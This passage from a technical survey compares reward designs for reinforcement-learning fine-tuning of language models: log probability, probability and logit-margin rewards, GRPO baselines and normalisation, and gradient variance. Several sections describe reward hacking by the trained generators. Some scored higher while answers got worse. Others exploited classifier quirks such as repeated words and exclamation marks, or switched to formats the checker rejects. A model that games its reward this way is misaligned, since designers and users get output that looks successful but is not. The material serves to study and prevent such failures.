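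The reward measures only whether a sentence leads to the right answer, so it is not surprising that a quarter of the facts were false. Some outputs were hardly facts, such as "The doctor is the one who killed the man", generated for a riddle about a murder. Leaking the answer is harder in this setup than in many others, because the generator is given the options but not told which is correct. Asserting an answer is therefore rewarded only when the guess is right.

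### Passing for a stronger model

*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) describes a cleaner comparison. The generator is Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model that answers questions. The judge is a much stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which stays frozen. It reads a question and an answer and must reply 1 if DeepSeek wrote the answer or 0 if not. The softmax of those two tokens' logits gives a probability $p$, so the judge acts as a two-label classifier of authorship. Correct answers play no part in training.

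Before the main experiments, a short pilot compared four rewards computed from the same judgment. Each run used GRPO for 374 updates with the same settings and random seed. The figures are accuracy gains in percentage points on about 300 validation questions per task. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and KodCode programming tasks.

| Reward | GSM8K | KodCode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability, $\log p$ | +21.0 | +5.7 | +13.3 |
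| Logit margin | +15.0 | +3.7 | +9.3 |
| Probability, $p$ | +17.7 | +0.3 | +9.0 |
| Verdict: 1 if $p > 0.5$, otherwise 0 | +11.7 | +3.0 | +7.3 |

With two labels, the first three rewards rank the answers in the same order and differ only in how far apart they score them. Under GRPO, the probability row also applies to the probability margin.

To see what the spacing does, take four answers to one question with $p$ of 0.02, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.95. Their GRPO advantages are:

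| Reward | $p=0.02$ | $p=0.30$ | $p=0.60$ | $p=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability | −1.67 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Logit margin | −1.44 | −0.20 | 0.31 | 1.34 |
| Probability | −1.29 | −0.48 | 0.38 | 1.39 |
| Verdict | −1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A log probability reward mostly pushes the generator away from the one very bad answer. Probability and logit margin rewards both put more weight on copying the best answer, and their advantages are so similar here that their similar mean gains are unsurprising. A weak student may learn faster by dropping its worst answers, but the pilot did not test that explanation.

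Log probability's lead of 4.0 points over the logit margin may be due to chance. Resampling the validation questions gives each mean gain a standard error of 1.8 to 2.0 points. If the errors are independent, the difference between two gains has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the lead is only about one and a half standard errors. These estimates don't include variation between random seeds, and the pilot used only one seed. The order of the other three rewards also changes between the tasks, with probability second on GSM8K and last on KodCode. The pilot only needed to choose a reward for the main experiments, and log probability was a reasonable choice.

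### The main runs, and what the graded reward adds

The main runs used log probability as the reward. They had 1,000 training questions per task, three seeds, and four sampled answers per question. CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions, and in Spider the answers are database queries. The comparison runs used a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table gives accuracy on held-out questions, averaged over the seeds.

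| Task | Before training | Log probability | Gain in points | Correctness reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 57.9% | 70.3% | 12.4 | 69.0% |
| GSM8K | 55.7% | 68.8% | 13.0 | 71.9% |
| KodCode | 38.8% | 44.3% | 5.4 | 47.0% |
| Spider | 47.9% | 59.8% | 11.9 | 59.0% |

All twelve runs with log probability improved on the starting model. Remarkably, a reward based on a question about authorship came close to one based on the true answers. One reason is that the judge's answers correlate with correctness. In one seed's runs, when a question received both right and wrong answers, the right ones had the higher average reward for 71% of such questions in CommonsenseQA and up to 90% in Spider.

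The other reason is that the attribution reward nearly always differs among the four answers in a group. At most 1.1% of its groups had four equal rewards, against 74% to 93% with the correctness reward. When all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, the generator can't learn anything from the correctness reward, but it can still learn from the attribution reward. On KodCode, the experimenters took groups in which all four programs failed and counted how many tests each program passed. In 61.8% of the pairs with different counts, the program that passed more tests had the higher reward, which is modestly better than the 50% expected by chance.

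They also edited correct answers to see what the judge responds to. Making an answer wrong by changing a final number, an operator or part of a query lowered the reward much more than adding a heading did. The correct version scored higher in 91.5% to 100% of comparisons. In the mathematics and multiple-choice tasks, however, the edit left the explanation intact, so the judge may have been reacting to the contradiction between the explanation and the final answer.

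A higher reward did not always mean better answers. Each question came up twice during training. The average $p$ was higher the second time in all twelve runs, but accuracy fell in two of them. On Spider, the average $p$ of wrong queries rose from 0.36–0.40 to 0.47–0.49.

### When the judge returns only a verdict

Many commercial models do not expose the probabilities of their tokens, so the experimenters asked GPT-5 Mini the authorship question ten times for each answer. If $m$ of the replies were yes, the reward was $\log\frac{m+1}{12}$, a rough estimate of $\log p$. The added 1 keeps the reward finite when $m$ is zero. One run requires 80,000 judgments, and the reward can take only eleven values.

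With one seed per task, accuracy rose by 13.3 points on CommonsenseQA, 6.9 on KodCode and 15.6 on Spider. On GSM8K it fell by 22.7 points, from 55.7% to 33.1%, while the share of yes votes rose from 84.9% to 88.0%. The student had started writing its final answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, which the answer-checking program does not accept. So the fall reflects the change of format at least as much as any loss of mathematical ability. GPT-5 Mini had also accepted most of the student's answers from the start, which left the reward little room to improve them.

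This problem can also occur with rewards other than attribution. In another run, DeepSeek judged whether Spider queries were correct. The student began wrapping its queries in explanatory prose, and its measured accuracy ended at 0%. Adding a format check to the reward would probably have prevented both failures. Using the logit margin, or any other function of the judge's score, would not have prevented them, because the judge did not penalize the format.

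### When the generator scores its own reasoning

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared similar formulas with a different scorer. Their generator writes a chain of reasoning, and the reward is the probability that the same generator then gives to a known reference answer. They trained Llama and Qwen models with three billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems, with two seeds each. These are averages over the four combinations of model and dataset:

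| Reward | Most probable answer, 32 samples per question | Randomly drawn answer, 32 samples | Most probable answer, 4 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of a sampled answer | 41.4% | 41.0% | 39.8% |
| Probability of the reference answer | 42.8% | 40.0% | 39.9% |
| Average probability of its tokens | 42.8% | 34.1% | 39.8% |
| Log probability of the reference answer | 42.6% | 30.7% | 39.4% |

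If the model always gives its most probable answer, the form of the reward hardly matters. With 32 samples per question, the three graded rewards lead the correctness reward by a little over a point, but with four samples the lead disappears. The correctness reward gave a tenth of the full reward for a wrong answer in the right format, so it isn't a pure yes-or-no version of the others.

Log probability falls far behind when the answer is drawn at random. It heavily penalises confident mistakes, so the model learns to spread its probability over several plausible answers. The best answer usually remains the most probable, but a random draw often picks another. This result probably doesn't carry over to a frozen classifier, because in these experiments the scorer and the generator are the same model, and every update also directly raises the probability of the reference answer.

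The probability reward fails on long answers. Llama gave the tokens of reference proofs an average log probability of about −1.29, so a proof of 100 tokens has a probability of around $10^{-56}$. Differences between numbers that small give the generator nothing to learn from, and the average was still −1.29 after training. Using log probability as the reward raised the average to −1.11, but this only matched ordinary supervised training. The chain of reasoning also shrank from 474 tokens to 9, so the model had practically stopped reasoning. A classifier's output does not shrink like this as the text gets longer, but a classifier reward could fail similarly if every early text had a target probability very close to zero.

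In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) avoid tiny products by averaging the token probabilities instead of multiplying them. They consider the product too sensitive to small differences such as synonyms. If a three-token answer has probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but raises the average only from 0.537 to 0.550. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that averaging made the reward work on long answers but had no clear benefit on short ones.

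Yu and colleagues also subtract the score that the reference answer gets without any reasoning, much as Liu and colleagues subtract the margin without the fact. They then clip the result to between 0 and 1. Suppose the score without reasoning is 0.50 and four chains of reasoning score 0.30, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.70. After clipping, their rewards are 0, 0, 0.05 and 0.20. The two worst chains now tie, so the subtracted score no longer acts only as a baseline but also changes which differences the generator can learn from.

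### A sampled verdict is not a threshold

"Yes-or-no reward" can mean a thresholded verdict or a sampled one, and the two differ in what they favour. In the attribution pilot, the verdict was 1 whenever $p$ exceeded 0.5, so an answer with $p = 0.4$ earned 0, the same as one with $p = 0.01$. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) instead samples the verdict from the judge's probabilities, so an answer with $p = 0.4$ earns a reward of 1 in 40% of cases, and its average reward equals $p$.

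Without group normalisation, a sampled verdict therefore gives the same average gradient as the probability. The verdict only adds noise, which more samples would average out. Thresholding discards how far $p$ lies from 0.5, and more samples would not recover that information. The same reasoning applies to the comparison by Kwiatkowski and colleagues, where the probability of the reference answer is the average of a reward for matching it exactly. That may be why those two rewards performed so similarly.

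### Scores from a preference model

The largest differences between formulas appear with a reward model trained on human preferences. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a small chat model. The reward model gives a new response the score $r$ and a reference response from the starting model the score $r_{\text{ref}}$. The sigmoid of $r - r_{\text{ref}}$ is the reward model's estimate of the chance that people would prefer the new response, so the difference plays the role of a two-label logit margin.

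Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the trained models' responses with those of the starting model, with a correction for length. A win rate of 50% means no improvement.

| Reward | Counterpart for a classifier | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score $r$ | Logit | 0.1% |
| Log of the sigmoid | Log probability | 47.6% |
| Sigmoid | Probability | 70.8% |

With the raw score, the responses became worthless while the reward kept rising. The logarithm, which Wang and colleagues had recommended, performed much better than the raw score but slightly worse than no training. This contradicts the ranking in the attribution pilot, where log probability performed best. The sigmoid and log versions are not exactly comparable, because the sigmoid version used ten separate reference responses and the log version used one high threshold, at the 85th percentile of the reference scores.

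Fu and colleagues argue that a reward should have limits, since very large values make it hard for PPO's value network to learn. The log of the sigmoid has an upper limit but no lower limit. Limits alone are not enough, though, as clipping the score to within one standard deviation of its running mean gave a win rate of 0.0%, perhaps because those limits rise along with the scores.

Here the reference score sits inside the sigmoid, so it moves the steep part of the curve as well as serving as a baseline. When a response's score improves from 3 to 4, the plain sigmoid rises by only 0.03, but with a reference score of 3 it rises by 0.23. Fu and colleagues found that the version without a reference did substantially worse. In the formula of Liu and colleagues, the subtracted term is outside the tanh, so it can't move the steep part of the curve.

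With GRPO, which has no value network, the reward formula mattered less. On a second dataset, the sigmoid finished ahead of the raw score for Llama-3.1-8B (win rates of about 62% and 52%) but behind it for Qwen3-4B (81% and 84%). Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that the sigmoid does little for the best checkpoint of a run. It mainly prevents quality from collapsing afterwards.

### Which choices the experiments can guide

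The evidence is strongest against using an unbounded raw score that isn't compared with a competing score. This reward came last in the experiment by Liu and colleagues and failed badly under PPO in the experiment by Fu and colleagues. The logit margin does include a competing score, and in the pilot it did about as well as the probability.

A graded reward is probably safer than a threshold. The threshold had the lowest average gain in the pilot and did worse than the tanh margin in both columns reported by Liu and colleagues. Keeping the grades also takes no extra work when the classifier already supplies them.

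The training algorithm seems to matter more than whether the reward is a probability or a log probability. For GRPO, log probability seems a sensible default when many early texts are far from the target, because it separates bad texts from very bad ones. For PPO with a value network, a reward bounded above and below is the more cautious choice. Both suggestions are based on very few runs.

There is almost no evidence about the margin over the runner-up. Only an experiment with three or more labels can test whether the choice of rival label matters. Liu and colleagues ran the only such experiment covered here, but their tanh reward changed both the rival and the scale, so it can't isolate the effect of the rival. A proper test would compare $p_t - \max_{k \neq t} p_k$ with $p_t$ on the same classifier with three or more labels.

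Such an experiment would also need more runs. In the attribution experiments, GSM8K accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.6 points across seeds. With that much noise, an experimenter would need about ten runs of each reward to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two points. Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran two, and the attribution pilot used one.

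## Why the gradient is noisy and how the reward is rescaled

The policy gradient is an average over every text the generator might write, but each update estimates it from a few samples. Several kinds of noise affect this estimate, and each needs a different remedy.

| Source of noise | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Few sampled texts | Four continuations stand in for all possible ones | A baseline, more samples |
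| One reward for every word | "The" gets the same credit as "superb" | A value network, shorter texts |
| Inputs of unequal difficulty | Some review openings nearly always lead to praise | A separate baseline for each input |
| A random downstream model | A prompt's reward depends on which rewrite a frozen model happens to sample | Averaging several draws |
| Classifier error | An exclamation mark raises the score for "positive" | A better classifier, or several |

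Gradient contributions from words that have nothing to do with sentiment cancel out over many texts, but in a single update they add noise whose variance grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens.

A frozen classifier makes the same mistake every time it scores a given text, so scoring the text again does not reduce the error. Mistakes that vary randomly from text to text average out over many texts, but consistent ones, such as overrating texts with exclamation marks, change the average gradient.

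### The variance of a one-text estimate

For a single weight, let $s = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. With reward $r$ and baseline $b$, one sampled text gives the estimate $(r-b)\,s$, whose variance is

$$\operatorname{Var} = \mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)^2 s^2\big] - (\nabla_\theta J)^2$$

Averaging $n$ independent texts divides this by $n$. The last term does not depend on $b$, so the best baseline minimises the first:

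$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}[r\,s^2]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}$$

This is an average reward that gives more weight to texts with a large $s^2$. In practice, designers use the plain average, which is easier to estimate and usually close to the weighted one.

The generator chooses between "superb" and "dull" with equal probability and receives a reward of 0.65 for "superb" or −0.20 for "dull". The table shows this case and the effect of adding 10 to both rewards.

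| Rewards | Baseline | Estimate from "superb" | Estimate from "dull" | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 and −0.20 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.100 | 0.2125 | 0.11 |
| 10.65 and 9.80 | 0 | 5.325 | −4.900 | 0.2125 | 5.11 |
| Either pair | Mean reward | 0.2125 | 0.2125 | 0.2125 | 0 |

Adding 10 to every reward leaves the average gradient unchanged but makes the estimate far noisier. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the gradient takes 28 draws with the original rewards and about 58,000 with the shifted ones. The baseline removes all the noise here only because there are two equally likely words. With many possible texts, some noise remains.

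A baseline that differs from token to token leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as it depends only on the input and the earlier tokens, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. PPO's value network is one such baseline.

### The margin as a fixed baseline of one half

With two labels, the probability margin is $2p - 1 = 2(p - \tfrac{1}{2})$. Using it as the reward is the same as rewarding $p$ with a baseline of one half and doubling the learning rate.

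Suppose there is no other baseline and the generator samples a clearly negative continuation, which the classifier gives a probability of only $p = 0.1$ of being positive. If the reward is $p$, it is above zero, so the update makes this continuation more likely. Training still works on average, because positive continuations get larger rewards and the probabilities must sum to 1. If the reward is the margin instead, it is −0.8, so the update makes the continuation less likely straight away.

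Subtracting a baseline of one half reduces the noise only if the generator already succeeds often enough. If $s^2$ is about the same for all texts, the noise depends on the average of $(p-b)^2$. The baseline changes that average from $\mathbb{E}[p^2]$ to $\mathbb{E}[p^2] - \mathbb{E}[p] + \tfrac{1}{4}$, which is lower only if the average $p$ exceeds 0.25. When every text has $p$ near 0.95, the margin cuts the average by 78%. When every text has $p$ near 0.05, the margin multiplies it by 81, and the update makes every sampled text less likely while giving little indication of what to write instead. For a rare target label, the margin without another baseline is therefore a worse reward than the plain probability.

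A learned or group baseline cancels the subtracted constant, so subtracting it neither helps nor harms. With three or more labels, the runner-up label's probability varies from text to text, so subtracting it does not act as a baseline.

### A saturated group

Late in training, the classifier may be nearly certain about every sampled text. Here is a group of four continuations with logit margins of 6, 7, 8 and 9:

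| Logit margin | Probability | Probability minus group mean | Normalised probability | Normalised logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.9975 | −0.0015 | −1.64 | −1.34 |
| 7 | 0.9991 | 0.00005 | 0.05 | −0.45 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0006 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.9999 | 0.0008 | 0.91 | 1.34 |

The probabilities in the saturated group have a standard deviation of about 0.0009. In a group with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.22, roughly 240 times as large. If training subtracts only the mean, the saturated group has almost no influence on the update. Dividing by the standard deviation gives it as much influence as any other group, whether its tiny differences come from better writing or from a superficial change such as an extra exclamation mark.

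The normalised probabilities mostly penalise the first text and are almost equal for the last two, while the normalised logit margins are evenly spaced across all four.

Rounding can worsen the problem. In the 16-bit bfloat16 format, the first probability rounds to 0.996 and the other three round to exactly 1. The three best texts therefore tie, each with a normalised advantage of 0.58, while the first text gets −1.73.

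Judges that give whole-number scores produce ties more often. *GRRM* (2026), a study of machine translation, reports that judges scoring one translation at a time frequently give the maximum score, which removes the differences between translations that training depends on. *GRRM* instead scores the candidates as a group.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Learning is slow when the reward is nearly flat across the texts the generator is likely to write, even without sampling noise. High variance in the reward across these texts is therefore useful, unlike high variance in the gradient estimate, which is unwanted.

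Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a limit on the gradient for a single input when rewards lie between −1 and 1:

$$\lVert \nabla_\theta J \rVert \le 6\,L\,\gamma\,\sigma_r^{2/3}$$

Here $L$ is the length of the text in tokens, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the generator's logits respond to its weights, and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the reward. If $\sigma_r$ falls by a factor of 1,000, the limit falls by a factor of 100. The limit applies however low the average reward is, so a generator whose reviews all have $p$ near 0.001 learns as slowly from the probability margin as one whose reviews are all nearly perfect.

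They looked for this problem in seven text-generation datasets, using GPT-2 and T5-base, which are now obsolete. In three datasets, many inputs had a low average reward that barely varied between outputs. The pretrained model often just continued the input text instead of doing the task, so all its outputs scored about equally badly. On NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about stories, inputs with more initial variation in reward changed more under reinforcement learning (a correlation of 0.48), but there was almost no such relationship under supervised training (0.05). The film-review dataset IMDB did not have the problem, since the rewards for most of its inputs either varied or had a high average from the start.

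Poor sampling could have explained these results, so the researchers also built classification tasks small enough that they could compute the gradient exactly. When pretraining had made a label very improbable, reinforcement learning still failed to learn it in a reasonable time, whereas supervised training learned it quickly.

On NarrativeQA, the default settings gave a training reward of 0.10, and a higher learning rate, a flatter output distribution and an entropy bonus all failed to raise it. Adding a supervised phase first raised it to 0.54. A much shorter supervised phase, with 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the optimisation steps, still reached 96% of the full version's reward. When the target label is rare, a brief supervised phase on examples of it is probably a better first step than any rescaling.

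Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales gradients for the whole batch at once, so inputs whose rewards barely vary still contribute very little compared with the others. Dividing each input's rewards by their own standard deviation gives those inputs more relative weight, but it can't help if the generator never samples a text that is better than the rest.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, extended the theory to show that a given improvement takes longer as reward variance shrinks, even if the reward model ranks every pair of texts correctly. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with six reward models, and treated a strong existing reward model as the ground truth. One of the six ranked texts exactly as the ground truth did but gave scores that were closer together. After all six were normalised to a common scale, its reward variance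 was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the other five, which ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the generator's own texts correctly.

The perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than the less accurate ones. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the generator's own texts. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. Correlations across six models are imprecise, and one of the six was built to have high accuracy and low reward variance, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. With longer training, the less accurate models' gains levelled off sooner, and the true reward could fall.

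A saturated probability margin resembles the squeezed reward model. With two labels, it ranks texts exactly as the logit margin does, but it gives nearly equal scores to texts that the classifier confidently assigns the same label. Razin and colleagues also found that the best reward model differed between generators, because scores that vary widely across one generator's texts may be nearly constant across another's. A designer can check this before training by sampling several texts per input from the generator and measuring how much each candidate reward varies among them.

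### Baselines made from other rewards

The simplest adaptive remedy is running whitening, which subtracts the running mean of recent rewards from each new reward and divides the result by their running standard deviation. Yuan and colleagues used it for their question generator and found that it stabilised learning. They also replaced random sampling with beam search, which keeps the most probable partial questions at each step, because they could not improve the rewards otherwise. Beam search does not draw texts in proportion to their probabilities, so the update is a biased estimate of the policy gradient.

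Running whitening uses one mean for all inputs. Suppose continuations of an easy review opening have an average margin of 0.8, continuations of a hard one average −0.2, and the running mean is 0.3. A continuation of the easy opening with a margin of 0.6 is worse than average for that opening but gets a positive advantage. A continuation of the hard opening with a margin of 0.1 is better than average for that opening but gets a negative advantage.

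A self-critical baseline adapts to each input by subtracting the reward of the greedy text, as Sancheti, Krishna and colleagues did for BLEU in style transfer. It requires one more generation and one more classifier call per input, and it works badly when the greedy text is atypical. If the greedy continuation scores 0.6 and sampled ones average 0.25, training makes most samples less likely, including some that score above average.

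A leave-one-out baseline needs no extra text, because the baseline for each text in a group is the mean reward of the others. With rewards of 0.65, 0.45, 0.10 and −0.20, the first text's baseline is 0.117 and its advantage is 0.533. Subtracting the mean of all four rewards instead gives an advantage of 0.40. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that for a group of $G$ texts, the leave-one-out advantage is always $G/(G-1)$ times the other, here 4/3. So although including a text's own reward in the mean breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the sampled text, it only shrinks the average gradient by a constant factor.

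### Fixed rescaling and per-input z-scores

Another option is to measure the mean and standard deviation once, with the starting model, and use those numbers throughout training. Liu, Hallinan and colleagues did this for their generator of background facts. Because the numbers are fixed, the rescaled reward rises whenever the original reward does. But as the generator gets better, almost every text earns a positive reward, and the fixed mean stops working as a baseline.

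Deng and colleagues normalised the rewards of several prompts sampled for the same input, as GRPO later did, and called the result a z-score. They did this because the sentiment of some sentences can be altered by changing only a word or two, so a frozen model scores higher on those sentences whatever the prompt.

The z-score was tested on sentiment rewriting, where the reward was a content score plus the probability of the target style. Without the z-score, training easily collapsed under the original settings. Rescaling rewards from the range 50 to 100 to the range −50 to 50 prevented the collapse, but across five random seeds the z-score version still reached higher rewards and varied less.

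Stretching the range in this way doubles the reward and subtracts 150. This is the same operation as turning $p$ into $2p - 1$, except that the zero point is 75 instead of one half. This crude baseline prevented much of the instability, which suggests that positive rewards for nearly every sample were a large part of the problem. The z-score's remaining advantage could come from using a separate mean for each input or from dividing by the standard deviation, and the ablation can't separate the two.

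### The objection to dividing by the group's standard deviation

Liu, Chen and colleagues accept GRPO's subtraction of the group mean but object to dividing by the standard deviation, because this gives more weight to questions whose rewards barely vary, namely those that are very easy or very hard for the generator. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, removes both this division and the division by text length. In tests on mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards, Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers than GRPO. That result mainly concerns the length division, and because they removed both divisions together, it can't show the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

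*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) quantifies the extra weight for right-or-wrong rewards. If the generator succeeds on a share $h$ of its attempts, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the gradient by

$$w(h) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{h(1-h)}}$$

The weight is 2 at $h = 0.5$ and about 10 at $h = 0.01$. With large groups, the weighted gradient is proportional to $\sqrt{h(1-h)}$, so a hard question with $h = 0.01$ still has only a fifth of the influence of one with $h = 0.5$. Without the division, it would have a twenty-fifth.

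The objection is much more serious for graded rewards. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, calculates that with eight samples and right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation lies between 0.35 and 0.54 whenever the rewards differ. Dividing by it can therefore change the relative weight of two groups by a factor of at most 1.51. The standard deviation of a classifier's probabilities has no such minimum, and division increases the relative weight of the saturated group above about 240 times. The study also describes eight texts of which seven tie and one scores slightly higher. After normalisation, the one gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others −0.35, exactly as if it were the only correct answer.

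Whether the extra weight is harmful depends on how much of the variation is real. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats a reward as a true value plus an independent error. In a group where the errors have a standard deviation of 0.02 and the true values one of 0.20, about 1% of the variance is error. In a group with the same errors but true values that have a standard deviation of only 0.01, the share is 80%. After the division, both groups count equally. Dropping the division improved both the quality and the diversity of the generator's answers when the reward model was trained on human preferences, but made little difference when the rewards were sparse and error-free.

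*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) also found that removing only this division raised the average score of Llama-3.1-8B by 0.06. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in the normalised gradient is inversely proportional to the reward variance, so halving the standard deviation of the reward quadruples the minimum noise. In image generation, *Pref-GRPO* (2025) attributes to the division an "illusory advantage", in which nearly equal scores produce large updates and the generator learns to exploit the scorer's quirks.

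Switching to the logit margin does not avoid the problem. Its standard deviation in the saturated group is 1.12 before any rescaling, so the rewards for near-certain texts already differ substantially. If those differences mean little, it is safer to use a probability or probability margin and subtract only the mean.

One compromise is to divide all rewards by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which keeps their scale steady while giving little influence to groups whose rewards barely differ. Another is to add a constant to each group's standard deviation before dividing. A constant of 0.01 would shrink the saturated group's advantages to 8% of their normalised size, but keep those of the group with probabilities from 0.2 to 0.8 at 96%.

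### When all the rewards are equal

No rescaling helps when every text in a group gets the same reward, which often happens with right-or-wrong rewards. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that, with eight samples per question, easy questions contributed to an average of 5.26 updates per run, while questions labelled unlearnable contributed to 2.14. When the questions labelled unlearnable contributed, the division gave them only 17% more weight, so how often a question contributes to an update matters more than how the update is scaled.

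Discarding tied groups also introduces a bias, according to *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026). Suppose a generator succeeds in 1% of attempts and training uses groups of four. Every remaining group contains at least one success, so its mean reward is at least 0.25, far above the true mean of 0.01. A correct answer then gets an advantage of at most 0.75 instead of 0.99. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales the advantage but doesn't remove this bias.

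Adding artificial failures to a tied group gives the original answers a nonzero advantage, but it is the same for each, so the generator can't learn which was best. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) added failures to groups in which every answer was correct. With eight correct answers, one added failure gives each correct answer an advantage of 0.33, and eight added failures give each 0.97. The larger advantages did not improve performance.

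### Outliers, clipping and ranks

A single extreme reward can hide the differences among the others. If four logit margins are 1, 2, 3 and 40, the normalised advantages are −0.64, −0.58, −0.52 and 1.73, and the first three texts look almost equally bad. Clipping the margins at 10 before normalising gives −0.85, −0.57, −0.28 and 1.70, which separates the first three again. But a ceiling of 5 would give all four texts in the saturated group the same reward. Ceilings also limit how much a generator can gain by exploiting the classifier.

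The clipping has to come before the normalisation. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) shows that a normalised advantage in a group of $G$ texts can never exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 1.73 for four texts and 2.65 for eight. An extreme value therefore no longer stands out after normalisation, although it has already moved the other values in the group closer together.

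PPO's clipping limits changes in token probabilities and does not change the reward. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Rewards as Labels* that fewer than 1% of tokens in their GRPO runs had moved more than 20% from their original probability. They argue that tokens in wrong answers can dominate an update if their probability has risen, because clipping does not cap that case. But in their measurements, such tokens made up 0.34% of those in wrong answers and had an average weight of 1.36, compared with about 1 for the rest, so their typical influence was small.

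Ranks remove outliers altogether. *HumorGen* (2026), which trains models to write jokes, tested advantages that depend only on a text's place in its group:

$$A_i = 1 - 2\,\frac{i-1}{G-1}$$

The best text has rank $i = 1$. Four texts get rewards of 1, 0.33, −0.33 and −1, from best to worst, whatever their scores. With two labels, the probability, log probability and logit margin rank texts identically, so they produce identical training under this scheme. The drawback is that a small lead in score earns the same reward as a large one. The joke writers had first kept the ordinary z-score for this reason.

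Groups of two have the same effect, even if the experimenter doesn't intend it. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that normalising two rewards keeps only the sign of their difference. With two labels and two samples per input, different forms of the margin therefore give identical rewards after normalisation, unless the experimenter adds a constant to the group's standard deviation.

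### Averaging several scores

When the reward is random, averaging repeated scores reduces that part of the noise. Deng and colleagues trained prompts for sentiment rewriting, and a frozen GPT-2 sampled the rewrites, so the same prompt could receive different rewards. They bootstrapped each reward four times to reduce the variance. Repeated calls don't reduce noise if the classifier returns the same number every time. Averaging different classifiers can cancel some of their separate mistakes, and Razin and colleagues suggest that it also lowers the chance of a flat reward.

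More calls per text are not always the best use of a budget. Let $\sigma_y^2$ be the variance of the reward between texts and $\sigma_c^2$ the variance between repeated scores of one text. With $n$ texts and $k$ scores each, the variance of the average reward is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_y^2 + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{k}\right)$$

Suppose $\sigma_y = 0.3$, $\sigma_c = 0.2$ and the budget covers 32 scoring calls. Scoring 32 texts once each gives a variance of 0.004, while scoring 8 texts four times each gives 0.0125. It is therefore better to score new texts than to rescore the same ones, unless writing a text costs much more than scoring it.

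The sampling budget can also vary between inputs. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026), a survey of image, video and audio generation, describes SuperFlow, which samples more outputs for prompts whose rewards vary widely and fewer for the rest. SuperFlow improved on the standard method by 1.7% to 16.0% with fewer training steps, but it also changed how credit is divided among the steps of image generation, so the gain can't be attributed to the sampling alone. With a classifier reward, the same approach would move samples away from reviews whose rewards are saturated and toward openings where the generator only sometimes succeeds.

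## How a generator exploits the classifier

Reward hacking occurs when a generator raises its reward without producing the text its designer wanted. For example, if a classifier consistently gives too much weight to exclamation marks, the generator can raise its reward by adding more of them.

### Why high scores lead to unfamiliar text

A classifier learns to separate labels on its training texts, most of which people wrote. This training doesn't constrain its scores on other kinds of text. For example, a toy sentiment classifier might add up a weight for each word, with 1.2 for "wonderful". One "wonderful" is good evidence of a positive review. But a continuation that repeats the word ten times gets log odds of 12, because no training review led to a lower score for such repetition. Modern classifiers are less crude, but they also extrapolate from patterns that worked on their training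 data.

In ordinary use this error would hardly matter, since few people write such reviews. Training a generator is different. It samples up to millions of texts and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, and texts with inflated scores are overrepresented among these. Suppose a text's score is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with standard deviations $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_e$. When a text scores above average, the expected share of its lead that comes from error is

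$$\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

With $\sigma_v = 1$, the share is 20% on familiar text, where $\sigma_e$ might be 0.5, and 80% on unfamiliar text, where $\sigma_e$ might be 2.

Selecting high-scoring outputs can widen the gap between score and quality even without training. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had the small model Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and judge its own work. The judge's approval rate exceeded the share of programs that passed the tests by 20 percentage points for programs picked at random, and by 59 points for the program it rated highest out of each 16. The share that passed rose only from 27% to 29%.

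### The same objective as an adversarial attack

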